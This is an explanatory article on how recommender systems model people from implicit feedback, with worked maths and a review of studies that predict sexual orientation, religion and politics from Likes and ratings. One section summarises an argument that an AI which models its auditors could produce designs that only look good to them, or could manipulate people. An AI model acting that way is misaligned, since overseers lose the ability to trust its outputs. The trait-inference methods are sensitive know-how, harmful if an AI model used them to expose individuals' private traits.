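# What recommender systems show about how much people's choices reveal

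## What is implicit feedback, and why compare a recommender with a problem-solving AI?

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show each user by predicting how the user will respond. Video services, music services and online shops all run one, because they stock far more than any customer will ever look through. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, described the problem as it stood at Netflix, where both worked. A typical member lost interest after 60 to 90 seconds of choosing, having looked over 10 to 20 titles and perhaps three of them in detail. The home page held about 40 rows of up to 75 videos each. The software had to get something the member wanted onto the first screen or two, and by the company's own count it influenced the choice behind about 80% of the hours people streamed. (Searches accounted for the other 20%.)

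Netflix's help page *How Netflix's Recommendations System Works* lists what goes into the prediction: what the member has watched and rated, what members with similar tastes have done, and facts about the titles such as genre and cast. Using other members' behaviour is the idea behind collaborative filtering, which predicts one user's choices from those of many others. It needs no descriptions of the items or the people, such as a label calling a film sad or a viewer lonely. The software works from a table of who chose what, and it usually reduces each person's history to a user vector, a list of numbers that represents that person in later calculations.

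A recommender learns some things about one person, such as that she gives up on subtitled films, and other things about people in general. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt mention that viewing of romances goes up around Valentine's Day in North America, and they found that their main ranking algorithm worked better when they mixed a good deal of popularity, which is the same for everyone, into the personal signals. General knowledge like this helps the software predict the behaviour of someone who has just joined, and it doesn't expose any particular person the way knowledge about one person can.

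### One evening on a video service

Suppose a viewer opens a video service on her television at nine in the evening. She scrolls past fifteen titles and reads the descriptions of three. She starts a crime drama, pauses it after ten minutes, skips back thirty seconds, and gives up on it at minute 25. Then she starts a baking contest, watches the episode to the end, and lets the next one begin. Before going to bed, she gives the contest a thumbs up.

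Each of the fifteen titles on her screen was an exposure, meaning one showing of an item to a user, whether or not the user responds. The thumbs up was explicit feedback, a deliberate statement of opinion. Nearly everything else she did was implicit feedback, behaviour that the service records as a by-product of use.

| What she did | What the service can record | Kind of feedback |
|---|---|---|
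| Passed over 13 titles | 13 exposures without a play | Implicit |
| Started two titles | 2 plays from 15 exposures | Implicit |
| Paused, then skipped back | Two events, each with a time | Implicit |
| Gave up on the drama | The minute at which she stopped | Implicit |
| Finished one episode and let the next begin | A completed episode, then a play she did not start by hand | Implicit |
| Pressed thumbs up | A rating | Explicit |

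The records of a real service look much like this. A data dictionary from Netflix (2022) lists the fields for each viewing session: profile, title, device type, start time, country, and a trace of events such as "start", "paused", "reposition" and "stopped". "Reposition" covers any jump forwards or backwards.

Exposures are easy to overlook in such a list, because nothing happens in most of them. The service needs them to distinguish a title that the viewer passed over from one that never reached her screen. They also let it compute what Gomez-Uribe and Hunt call the take-rate, the fraction of recommendations offered that lead to a play. For this evening, the take-rate is 2 out of 15, or about 13%. An exposure only means that the title was on the screen, and the viewer may not have looked at it.

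Netflix used to depend on explicit feedback. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt write that when its main business was sending DVDs by post, a star rating was the main sign that a member had watched a film at all, and engineers treated recommendation as predicting how many stars a person would give. Streaming gave the company records of what people watched, when, on which device and how intensively, and it concluded that there were much better ways to help people find videos than looking only for a high predicted rating. Its help page now tells new members that once they start watching, their behaviour will "supersede" any favourites they named when they signed up.

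The change makes feedback harder to interpret. A person who presses thumbs up means to tell the service something, and she can also choose not to respond or misstate her opinion. A pause is harder to hide, but its meaning is less clear. Morgan & Morgan's *Does Netflix Track What You Watch?* (2026), an article from a law firm seeking clients among Netflix subscribers, acknowledges that a pause could simply mean someone left the room. Engineers partly address this by combining signals. To predict whether a member meant to go back to a half-watched title, Netflix's algorithm looked at how long ago she stopped, whether she stopped in the middle or near the beginning or end, what she had watched since, and on which devices. This gives a better guess about her intention, but it is still a guess. Many households also share one account, so the viewing may come from more than one person.

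### What services log

Texas and Florida have both sued Netflix over this logging. In *Texas's Original Petition and Application for Temporary and Permanent Injunctions* (2026), filed in May, the state alleges that Netflix misled subscribers by collecting behavioural data on a huge scale while presenting itself as an alternative to advertising-funded companies. According to the petition, Netflix logs plays, pauses, rewinds, rewatching, search terms, scrolling, the titles people abandon and when, ratings, device and location. Florida sued in September 2026. MediaPost's *Florida Accuses Netflix Of Privacy 'Bait-And-Switch'* describes that complaint as nearly identical to the Texas one, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

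These are all allegations, and Netflix disputes them. Netflix said the Texas suit "lacks merit and is based on inaccurate and distorted information" (CBS News, *Texas AG Ken Paxton sues Netflix, claims streaming giant spied on children*). In response to the Florida suit, it said that it discloses its data collection in its Privacy Statement and Terms of Use (Gizmodo, *Florida Sues Netflix Over Streamer’s Collection of Data From Minors*).

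The petition's larger numbers deserve some caution. Texas cites a post on a database vendor's website for the claim that Netflix collects about 5 petabytes of behaviour logs a day. For the claim of 160,000 data points every 30 seconds, it cites a short video in which the head of a venture capital firm talks about a client. The basic list of events does not depend on the lawsuits, because Netflix's *Privacy Statement* says that the company collects playback events such as play and pause, viewing history, search queries, app clicks, text input, page views and the time and duration of access. The parties mostly dispute whether Netflix told its customers clearly enough, and what it did with the data once it began to sell advertising in 2022.

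The same statement shows why a system that learns from "choices alone" is an idealisation. Netflix also collects identifiers for the viewer's device and for other devices on her home network, and an internet address that can show which postal code she is in. Advertising companies may supply demographic information and her likely interests. Netflix says that its recommendations take account of the time of day, the device and the preferred language, but not demographic information such as age or gender. Still, an outsider who learns that a service has inferred something about a person cannot assume that it did so from her viewing.

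Andriiko (2026) reports on the Ukrainian news site ForUa that an independent developer claims to have taken apart TikTok's code and found more than 25 AI models that run on the phone and more than 50 signals, including battery level, screen brightness and the gyroscope. Nobody has confirmed this, and Andriiko cautions that analyzing the code does not show that every mechanism is active for every user.

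### Base rate and AUC

Trait inference means using data about a person to predict a characteristic they have not stated. The interesting cases involve sensitive traits, such as political opinion, sexual orientation, religion or health. Claims about these predictions are easy to exaggerate, and two measures help in interpreting them.

The base rate is the share of a population that has a given trait, and it is all a guesser has to go on without data about a person. Suppose 100 of a service's 1,000 viewers have some illness, a base rate of 10%. A guesser who answers "no" every time is right about 900 of them, so a predictor can be 90% accurate without using any information about individual viewers. If the predictor instead picks out 50 viewers as ill and 25 of them are, half of its picks are correct. That is five times the base rate, so its picks do carry information about who is ill.

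AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random person with the trait above a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose a predictor gives two ill viewers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy viewers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The 0.9 is higher than all three healthy scores, and the 0.4 is higher than two of them. The ill viewer therefore scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.83.

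Because AUC compares one person from each group, it does not change with the base rate. This lets a reader compare studies of common and rare traits, but a high AUC can mislead when the trait is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 viewers have a rare condition, and a predictor flags 80 of them along with 990 of the 9,900 others. Its AUC is 0.85, counting a tie as half a win. Yet only 80 of the 1,070 people it flags, or 7.5%, have the condition, even though the predictor has learned a good deal about which sort of person tends to be ill.

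### Solvers, adoption and human models

A solver is an AI system built to produce answers in one technical field, such as proofs, molecules or code. Unlike a film recommender, it has no obvious need for information about its users' tastes, but they still choose among its outputs. Adoption is a person's choice to use some of a solver's outputs and leave the others. A chemist who asks for twenty candidate molecules and sends three to the laboratory has adopted three and passed over seventeen.

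Whether a solver should learn from that is disputed, because some researchers would prefer solvers to know as little about people as possible. The best-known argument for this is *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Kumar and Garrabrant, who worked at DeepMind and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. A human model here means information inside an AI system that lets it predict what people believe, want or will accept. Kumar and Garrabrant write about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, but their main argument also applies to narrower systems.

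Suppose an AI designs a mass transit system for a new city, and planners audit it by first testing it on invented cities. If the designs look good, how far the planners should trust them depends on how the AI came to produce them. If it knows about transit and nothing about planners, the designs probably look good because they are good. If it also knows what planners approve of, a bad design may look good because it matches what they approve of. As an invented example, say that half of all candidate designs are good and that good ones always look good. If one bad design in ten also looks good, then a good-looking design is good with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), about 91%. If knowledge of the planners raises the share of bad designs that look good to six in ten, the probability falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3), about 63%, even though the planners see the same thing in both cases. Kumar and Garrabrant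 compare this to a student who revises from past papers, for whom a better score reveals less about knowledge of the subject.

Their next reason is that mistakes in building the system would do more damage. A system that models human preferences accurately but pursues their opposite because of a programming error is worse than one that malfunctions while solving abstract puzzles. Good knowledge of psychology also makes it easier to manipulate people or hide things from them, and outsiders can pressure a system that pursues human values by threatening those values. They also raise two worries that are more speculative. A detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and predicting people might produce goal-seeking parts inside the system, though they think this adds only a small risk.

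Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge the drawbacks of avoiding human models and say their arguments are not meant to be decisive. It is unclear how anyone would use a system without human models to improve the future, since even a superb theorem prover would not do so by itself. Turning someone's vague wish into an exact specification seems to require some understanding of that person. Modelling people may also be the best way to perform well on some tasks. Another difficulty, which they do not dwell on, is that people who supervise and correct an AI's reasoning are teaching it about themselves, so a strict ban on human models would rule out some useful supervision.

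Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even "independent" tasks leak a little information about the people who set them, since a puzzle carries traces of its designer. People's decisions to adopt or reject a solver's outputs may also leak information, possibly more. Kumar and Garrabrant's example of a human model is an accurate predictor of people's yes-or-no approval of described outcomes, and a log of adopted and rejected outputs is a list of yes-or-no verdicts. They acknowledge that engineers already select for designs that get past them when they reject a bad design and repair the system, but they consider this pressure weaker than optimisation within the system itself. Training a solver on its adoption record would make the pressure part of that internal optimisation.

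A problem-solving AI that sees which of its outputs people use gets the same kind of record as a recommender, showing who the person was, what they were shown, and the few items they chose. A chemist picks a molecule mostly for chemical reasons, though, while a viewer picks a film mostly for personal ones. Recommenders have large records, and their viewers' traits are sometimes known, so researchers have been able to measure how much this kind of record reveals about the person choosing and about people in general.

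## How does a recommender turn clicks and watch time into a model of a person?

Much of the research on learning from implicit feedback goes back to *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008), in which Hu, Koren and Volinsky described a recommender they had built from the logs of about 300,000 television set-top boxes. They adapted matrix factorisation, which replaces a huge table of users and items with a short list of numbers for each user and another for each item. The logs recorded which channel each box showed and when, but contained no ratings.

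The technique had already done well on star ratings. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) says the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict members' film ratings, had shown it to be better than the older method of looking for similar users or items. *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) still calls the version for implicit feedback "a competitive benchmark".

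### The table

The data form a table with a row for each user $u$ and a column for each item $i$. Each cell holds an observation $r_{ui}$, which in the television system was the number of times the user watched the programme, with partial viewings counted as fractions. Watching 70% of a show gives $r_{ui} = 0.7$, watching it twice gives $r_{ui} = 2$, and never watching it gives $r_{ui} = 0$. The service aired about 17,000 programmes over four weeks, and the table had roughly 5 billion cells. About 32 million of them, well under 1%, were nonzero.

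It is tempting to read $r_{ui}$ as a rating, with more watching meaning more liking. Hu and colleagues argue against this. A person may watch her favourite film once and a series she only quite likes every week. What repetition does provide is evidence that the first viewing was no accident. So they split each observation into two quantities. The preference $p_{ui}$ records whether the user watched at all:

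$$p_{ui} = 1 \text{ if } r_{ui} > 0, \qquad p_{ui} = 0 \text{ if } r_{ui} = 0$$

The confidence $c_{ui}$ sets how much weight that yes or no deserves:

$$c_{ui} = 1 + \alpha r_{ui}$$

The engineers choose the constant $\alpha$, and 40 worked well in their experiments. At that value, a programme the user never watched gets a confidence of 1, one watched in full once gets 41, and one watched in full twice gets 81.

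This split handles partly watched shows crudely. If the crime drama that the viewer gave up on at minute 25 lasts 50 minutes, $r_{ui}$ is 0.5 and $p_{ui}$ is 1, so the formula counts a show she abandoned as one she likes, only with less confidence than a show she finished. Hu and colleagues note that one could require a minimum amount of watching before $p_{ui}$ becomes 1. They also replaced the confidence formula with a logarithmic one that grows more slowly, because some boxes recorded the same programme for hours every day. When a box stayed on one channel long after the viewer had probably wandered off or fallen asleep, they reduced the value of each later programme, so that the third show after a channel change counted half and the fifth counted almost nothing.

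### The objective and its solution

The model gives each user a vector $x_u$ and each item a vector $y_i$. Both are lists of $f$ numbers, where $f$ is the number of factors, typically between 20 and 200. The predicted preference is the inner product of the two, written $x_u^T y_i$: multiply the first number of one by the first number of the other, do the same with the second numbers and so on, and add up the results. Training looks for the vectors that make this cost as small as possible:

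$$\sum_{u,i} c_{ui}\,(p_{ui} - x_u^T y_i)^2 \;+\; \lambda\left(\sum_u \|x_u\|^2 + \sum_i \|y_i\|^2\right)$$

The bracket in the first sum is the prediction error for one cell. Squaring it gives large errors extra weight, and multiplying by $c_{ui}$ gives more weight to errors on well-supported cells. The sum covers every cell, including the billions of zeros. In the second part, $\|x_u\|^2$ is the sum of the squares of the numbers in $x_u$, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for large numbers, which makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. Engineers choose $\lambda$ by testing several values on held-back data.

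Finding all the vectors at once is hard, but finding half of them is easy. If the item vectors stay fixed, the best vector for each user has an exact formula:

$$x_u = (Y^T C^u Y + \lambda I)^{-1}\, Y^T C^u p(u)$$

$Y$ is the table of item vectors, one per row, and $Y^T$ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. $C^u$ is a square table with this user's confidences down the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. $p(u)$ is the column of her preferences, $I$ is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), and the exponent $-1$ means the matrix inverse. Setting the slope of the function being minimized to zero gives $f$ linear equations in $f$ unknowns, and the formula is their solution. A matching formula gives the item vectors when the user vectors are fixed. The software alternates between the two formulas, usually for about ten rounds, and no step increases the function's value.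 Part of the sum treats all items alike and is the same for every user, so the software can compute it once and then correct it for the few items each person watched, without processing every zero for every user.

The formula also separates knowledge about people in general from knowledge about one person. The item vectors come from everybody's behaviour, but once they are known, a user's vector depends only on her own row of the table, so no one else needs to see that row. *Stronger Privacy for Federated Collaborative Filtering With Implicit Feedback* (Minto, Haller and colleagues, 2021) describes a system built on this property. A server sends the item vectors to each phone, and the phone applies the formula to its owner's history. The user vector never leaves the phone, which sends back only small, deliberately randomised corrections to the item vectors.

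### A worked example

Suppose a service has three items and uses two factors. It has already learned the item vectors below from other viewers' behaviour. The first number could be labelled "food" and the second "crime", but the calculation doesn't use these labels. The user has watched one full episode of the baking contest and nothing else. To keep the figures small, let $\alpha = 4$ and $\lambda = 1$.

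| Item | Vector $y_i$ | $r_{ui}$ | $p_{ui}$ | $c_{ui}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking contest | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Crime drama | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Murder mystery in a restaurant kitchen | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Call her vector $(a, b)$. The inner products are $a$ for the baking contest, $b$ for the crime drama and $a + b$ for the kitchen mystery. Leaving out the penalty on the item vectors, which are fixed, her share of the cost is

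$$5(1 - a)^2 + b^2 + (a + b)^2 + (a^2 + b^2)$$

The vector $(1, 0)$ predicts the baking contest perfectly, but it also predicts that she has watched the kitchen mystery, which she hasn't, and its loss is 2. Setting the slopes of the loss to zero gives two equations, $7a + b = 5$ and $a + 3b = 0$, whose solution is $a = 0.75$, $b = -0.25$. That vector has a loss of 1.25, the lowest possible.

Her scores are now 0.75 for the baking contest, −0.25 for the crime drama and $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$ for the kitchen mystery. She hasn't watched the drama or the mystery, but the mystery ranks well above the drama because it resembles something she finished.

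If the service recommends the mystery and she watches all of it, that cell's preference becomes 1 and its confidence becomes 5. The equations change to $11a + 5b = 10$ and $5a + 7b = 5$, and her vector moves to about $(0.87, 0.10)$. The second number has gone from negative to slightly positive, so the crime drama's score rises from −0.25 to 0.10, although she still hasn't watched any of it. A second baking episode would have moved her vector only to $(0.84, -0.28)$, because a repeat raises the confidence of a preference already in the model.

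One can also split any score into contributions from past actions. After both viewings, the crime drama's 0.10 is the sum of −0.48 from the baking contest and +0.58 from the kitchen mystery. Hu and colleagues used this to explain recommendations to viewers. When their system recommended *Spider-Man* to one household, the largest contributions came from *Batman: The Series*, *Superman: The Series* and other children's cartoons. The top five programmes accounted for only 40% of the score, and the rest came from many smaller contributions.

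### What an empty cell means

Most of the table is empty, and an empty cell is ambiguous. Hu and colleagues point out that a person who did not watch a show may dislike it, may never have heard of it, or may have been watching something else at the same hour. With star ratings, engineers ignore the empty cells. That fails here because every remaining cell has a preference of 1, so the model could fit them all about equally well by giving every user the same vector and every item the same vector. Khawar and Zhang (2017) make the same point about fitting only the items people consumed in *Conformative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Data*. So the 2008 model keeps the empty cells as zeros and gives each a small weight.

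The weight given to an unwatched title changes its score, even when the person's viewing history is the same. In the worked example, before she watched the kitchen mystery, its cell had a weight of 1 and its score was 0.5. If the service knew that the mystery had never appeared on her screen, a weight of 0 would be sensible. Her vector would then be $(0.83, 0)$ and the mystery would score 0.83. If the service had shown her the title on many nights and she had always passed over it, a weight of 5 might be sensible, and the score would drop to 0.19.

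Hu and colleagues gave every empty cell the same weight because it saved a great deal of computation, but wrote that a more careful treatment would vary the weight, for instance by whether the programme was available. A record of what each person was shown makes that possible, though choosing the weights still takes judgement. *Fast Matrix Factorization for Online Recommendation with Implicit Feedback* (2017) describes the usual rule as giving untouched items a value of zero and a weight above zero, and says both are crucial to performance. The 2025 study of repeated feedback instead sets the weight of untouched items to zero. Khawar and Zhang used groups of people with the same taste. If a large group has never consumed an item, the group is probably not interested, since it is less likely that all of its members failed to hear of it. In a set of film ratings with the scores removed, their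 method found a group of about 21% of users in which roughly 60% had seen each of *Armageddon*, *GoldenEye* and *Con Air*, compared with 1% to 6% of everyone else. Their system beat several standard methods, including the weighted one, on film and supermarket data.

### How well it predicts

Hu and colleagues trained their system on four weeks of viewing and tested it on the following week, removing programmes a household had already watched because those are easy to predict. For each household, the system ranked all the programmes, and the researchers measured how far down the list the watched ones appeared. In a random ranking, they would appear 50% of the way down on average. The average was 16.5% when every household got the same list, ranked by popularity, and 8.4% for the factor model with 200 factors.

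So knowledge about people in general accounted for most of the improvement over guessing, and individual histories then cut the remaining error roughly in half. Separating preference from confidence also improved the results. With 100 factors, the full model scored 8.6% (lower is better), compared with 10.5% for a version that used only the yes or no and 13.4% for one that treated the amount watched as a degree of liking.

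Apart from households with almost no history, those that watched more were no easier to predict. This surprised the researchers, who suspected that heavy viewing often meant several people were sharing one television. They also acknowledged that the test rewards predicting what people will watch, while a recommender is supposed to find things they would otherwise have missed.

### Reading the actions in order

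The 2008 model adds up a person's viewing and ignores its order. Many current systems keep the order by using a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that builds the Netflix home page. Its input includes a sequence of past actions, each reduced to four codes for the title, the type of action, how long ago it happened and how long it lasted. "Watched *Orange Is the New Black* for 50 minutes, 30 days ago" takes four codes, while a general-purpose language model would need about 16. The input also includes attributes of the profile and the circumstances of the request, such as the day of the week. The network then generates the page row by row and title by title, much as a language model writes a sentence.

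In a 14-day test on live members, the best version raised Netflix's main engagement measure by 0.24% over the existing system, which Wang and colleagues call one of the largest gains from an algorithm in recent years. The page also loaded faster. Members' latest actions changed their recommendations quickly, but after a day or two the recommendations went back to reflecting long-term taste. Making the network about 7.5 times larger cut its training error by roughly 1.3%, while giving it richer information about the member and the request cut it by about 6.9%. Wang and colleagues say the two experiments are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that the information mattered more than the size of the network.

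Other services use much longer histories. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes the system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. One part of the network processes the last 20 videos, along with details such as playing time, likes and comments. Another processes 256 videos that the person engaged with strongly, and a third covers up to 100,000 videos by grouping similar ones and keeping a representative of each group. At the time of the report, the system handled about a quarter of the recommendation requests on Kuaishou's main apps. *Make It Long, Keep It Fast* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a ByteDance model that uses sequences of 10,000 actions on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. Netflix engineers have also tried writing the history as text. In *GenRec* (2026), each training example is a short conversation in which the "user" supplies a history and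 a task, and the correct reply is what the member did, such as play, abandon or give a thumbs up.

Recommenders still use a user vector, but a network now computes it from the person's history, whereas older systems solved equations. X (2026), the social network formerly called Twitter, describes the code behind its "For You" feed, and a companion document (X, 2026) sets out the steps. One network turns a person's features and engagement history into a vector, another turns every post into a vector, and the software fetches the posts whose vectors have the largest inner product with the person's. A second, slower model then ranks those posts. Meta's account of Instagram's Explore page, the *Instagram Explore AI system*, describes a similar design, in which one stage uses the person's engagement history to fetch photos and videos and two more stages rank them.

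A stored user vector can also be used for other purposes. According to *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026), the company keeps vectors for titles, games and member profiles in a central store that supplies its other models. *TokenMinds* (2026) describes a large video platform whose ranking systems already use a user vector from a transformer, which was trained on watch histories to predict the next video and the viewer's engagement.

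### Several responses, one score

The television model predicts one thing, whether the person will watch. A modern feed usually predicts many responses and then combines them. X's model estimates the probability of 15 actions for each post, among them liking, replying, reposting, sharing, lingering, following the author, muting, blocking and reporting. The score is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k \, P(\text{action}_k)$$

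$P(\text{action}_k)$ is the predicted probability that this person will take action $k$ on this post, and $w_k$ is the weight the company gives that action. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights.

The invented figures below show how this works for two videos.

| Response | Weight | Probability, video A | Probability, video B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Like | 5 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
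| Share | 10 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| "Not interested" | −20 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| **Score** | | **0.60** | **1.00** |

The viewer is more likely to finish video A, but video B ranks first because she is more likely to like and share it. If the company cuts the weights on liking and sharing to 1, A scores 0.43 and B scores 0.41, so A ranks first even though the predictions about her haven't changed. The ranking of a feed therefore reflects the company's priorities as well as the person's habits, and an outsider who sees only the feed can't easily separate them.

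X's description leaves out the values of the weights. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* dates the release to 20 January 2026, and X updated it in May. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, doubts that publishing part of the code brings much clarity. Twitter's earlier release, before the company became X, did include weights. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that predicted negative feedback had a high weight in that release and that platforms often change such weights.

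Kuaishou's engineers found hand-set weights unsatisfactory. They count hundreds of competing goals across users, creators and the platform, and write that defining a good recommendation is far harder than checking a mathematical answer. They replaced the weights with a network that has a separate branch for each type of response, such as a click, a long view or a like. A last layer combines the branches with information about the user and the video into a single number, the P-Score, so the balance between responses can differ from person to person. Training compares the P-Score with all the recorded responses at once. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that also corrects for video length, since people naturally spend more time on longer videos whether or not they like them better, and that trains on viewers' actual responses as well as predicted ones.

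Netflix's method is similar to the 2008 method. For every title that appeared on the page, a reward system turns the member's response into one number, which is positive if she watched the title, larger for a binge than for ten minutes of a film, and negative if she abandoned it. The sign of the reward becomes a yes-or-no label and its size becomes the weight on that label, which matches the earlier split into preference and confidence. The main difference is that an abandoned title can now count as a confident negative. The training also adds randomly chosen titles as negative examples, much as the 2008 method gave unwatched titles a zero with a low weight, and this makes the model more cautious about titles that few people have been shown.

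### What the vector holds

The television system's input identified a box and listed the programmes it showed and for how long. It had no fields for viewers' age, religion or politics. Some current systems include a few personal facts. Kuaishou's network receives the user's age and gender along with the viewing history, and Netflix's *GenRec* includes country, length of membership and subscription plan. But all of these systems are trained to predict people's responses to items, not their personal characteristics.

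The numbers in the vector aren't labelled either. Khawar and Zhang describe the factors that matrix factorisation produces as "not interpretable". A single number has no fixed meaning because applying the same rotation to every user vector and item vector leaves all the inner products and the value of the cost function unchanged. "Food" and "crime" in the worked example could just as well have been two mixtures of food and crime.

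Training adjusts the model to reduce its error in predicting the next response. If people who share a characteristic also tend to watch, skip or finish different things from everyone else, vectors that separate them from other people give better predictions. The vectors may then encode that characteristic even though nobody entered it. A characteristic unrelated to anyone's responses doesn't improve predictions, so training doesn't favor encoding it.

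## Which sensitive traits have been predicted from records of choice, and how accurately?

Researchers nearly always use the same method to measure how well a large record of people's choices predicts their politics, religion or health. They find people whose traits they already know, from a profile or a survey, and collect a record of what those people chose. A program learns from most of these people which choices go with which traits, then predicts the traits of the rest. This method shows how well someone could predict a trait from the record if they set out to, but not whether a recommender's own vectors already contain the trait.

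The records range from public endorsements on a social network, which people make deliberately, to listening logs, which are collected automatically. Film ratings and public playlists fall in between. The strongest published results come from the more deliberate records.

### Facebook Likes

The best-known test is Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel's *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013). They studied 58,466 American volunteers who had used a Facebook application called myPersonality and agreed to share their profiles, test results and Likes. A Like was a user's public endorsement of almost anything with a presence on Facebook, such as a musician, a brand, a book or a joke.

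The data formed a yes-or-no table with a row for each volunteer and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, with about 10 million cells marked yes. The researchers compressed each row into 100 numbers with singular-value decomposition, which is closely related to the matrix factorisation that recommenders use. They fitted a formula that predicts a trait from a weighted sum of those numbers. To test it, they divided the volunteers into ten groups and predicted the trait for the people in each group with a formula fitted to the other nine.

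The researchers took most of the traits from what volunteers had entered in their profiles, using the "Interested in" field for sexual orientation. They judged ethnic origin from profile pictures and used surveys for smoking, drinking, drug use and whether volunteers' parents had stayed together.

| Distinction | Make-up of the group | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| African American or white | 7,000 users, 14% African American and 73% white | 0.95 |
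| Male or female | 57,505 users, 62% female | 0.93 |
| Gay or straight, men | 4.3% gay | 0.88 |
| Democrat or Republican | 9,752 users, 65% liberal | 0.85 |
| Christian or Muslim | 18,833 users, 90% Christian | 0.82 |
| Gay or straight, women | 2.4% gay | 0.75 |
| Single or in a relationship; smoking, drinking and drug use | 46,027 users for relationships, about 1,200 or fewer for each habit | 0.65 to 0.73 |
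| Parents together until the user was 21, or not | 766 users, 56% together | 0.60 |

Kosinski and colleagues reported these figures as percentages, writing for example that the model distinguished gay from straight men "in 88% of cases". The figures are AUCs, so each case here is a pair of men, one gay and one straight, which is easier to judge than a single man. Other writers often miss this distinction. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems* that the study predicted a range of traits, including happiness and parental separation, with 85–95% accuracy. The AUC for parental separation was 0.60, not far above guessing.

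For numerical traits, the study reported the correlation between predicted and actual values, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was highest for age, at 0.75. The volunteers' ages had a standard deviation of 10 years, so guessing the average age for everyone would typically miss by about 10 years, while a prediction with this correlation would miss by about 6.6. The correlation for intelligence was 0.39, which reduces the typical error on the usual IQ scale from 15 points to about 14. For satisfaction with life, it was only 0.17.

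Among the personality traits, openness to experience was predicted most accurately, with a correlation of 0.43. Kosinski and colleagues point out that when people take the openness questionnaire twice, their two scores correlate at only 0.50, so a person's Likes are about as informative as the questionnaire. That is partly because a short questionnaire is unreliable. For the other personality traits, the correlations were roughly half of those between repeated questionnaire scores.

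Later work on social media gives similar figures. A meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, summarised in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, found correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 for the five standard personality traits. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans with a correlation of up to 0.43, though they used written posts as well as Likes.

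Few predictions depended on obvious clues. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page. The model relied mostly on popular items that each carried a little information, such as Britney Spears and *Desperate Housewives*, both moderately associated with being gay. Some associations have no obvious explanation. Liking curly fries, for example, was among the best predictors of high intelligence.

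The volunteers weren't typical of the population. They were 25.6 years old on average, and they had chosen to take psychological tests on Facebook. The Association for Psychological Science's *Classical or Country?* raises the same concern about a later study of music and personality that recruited from the same application. The earlier study could test its predictions of sexual orientation only on men who had stated an interest in men or in women on their profiles. Gay men who hide their orientation have the most to lose from such a prediction, and they may be more careful about what they endorse in public, so the 0.88 may not apply to them.

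Kosinski and colleagues argue that Likes resemble browsing histories, searches and purchases, so similar predictions should work on those records too, but their experiment didn't test this. Predictions from those records could be less accurate, because people may use public Likes to show others who they are, or more accurate, because a log contains many more events and is harder to fake.

### Film ratings

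A year earlier, Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis (2012) showed in *BlurMe* that a recommender could infer a person's gender from film ratings alone if a fairly small number of other users had stated theirs. Their main data set was MovieLens 1M, a public collection of about a million ratings by 6,040 people. Strucks, Slokom and Larson (2019) repeated the experiment in *BlUrM(or)e* and reported that the original method identified gender correctly for 80.2% of users, with an AUC of 0.85.

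The 80.2% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because 4,331 of the 6,040 users are men, so guessing "man" every time would be right for about 72% of users. Using the ratings eliminated about 30% of the errors that this guess would make. Strucks and colleagues compare the method with a random classifier, which is right 50% of the time. When they rebuilt the method, they got only 76%, because the original paper left out some settings. Rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1 raised this to 81%, and a later deep learning system reached 82%.

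Ratings are explicit feedback, but they also record which films a person chose to rate. One method in *BlurMe* ignored the stars and used only this record. Its AUC for predicting gender was 0.81, compared with 0.86 for the best method that used the stars. In the reproduction, the figures were 0.77 and 0.81. The comparison is rough because the methods differ in other ways, but it suggests that most of the information about gender was in which films people rated rather than how much they liked them. This is some evidence that a record of films watched would also reveal gender.

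Knowing which interests people associate with a trait can help predict whether a particular person has it. Roy and colleagues surveyed 630 people about which film genres they associated with men and with women. For each user in two sets of film ratings, they counted the rated films in the "male" and "female" genres and added these counts to the ratings as input. All four methods they tried then identified gender better than they did from the ratings alone.

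A recommender can also influence what it learns about users, because it decides which items to show them. Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues (2013) designed an attack in which the system asks a user to rate films selected to help it infer a private trait. The user would see only an ordinary request for ratings.

### Public playlists

Tricomi, Pajola and colleagues (2024), in *All of Me*, asked whether an outsider could learn about Spotify users from the playlists they make public. They recruited 739 people through music groups on Reddit, Facebook and Telegram, asked them about 16 characteristics, and downloaded their 10,286 public playlists. They described each playlist with 111 numbers covering its genres, the popularity of its artists, audio measures such as "danceability", and other facts such as its length and the years in which its owner had added songs.

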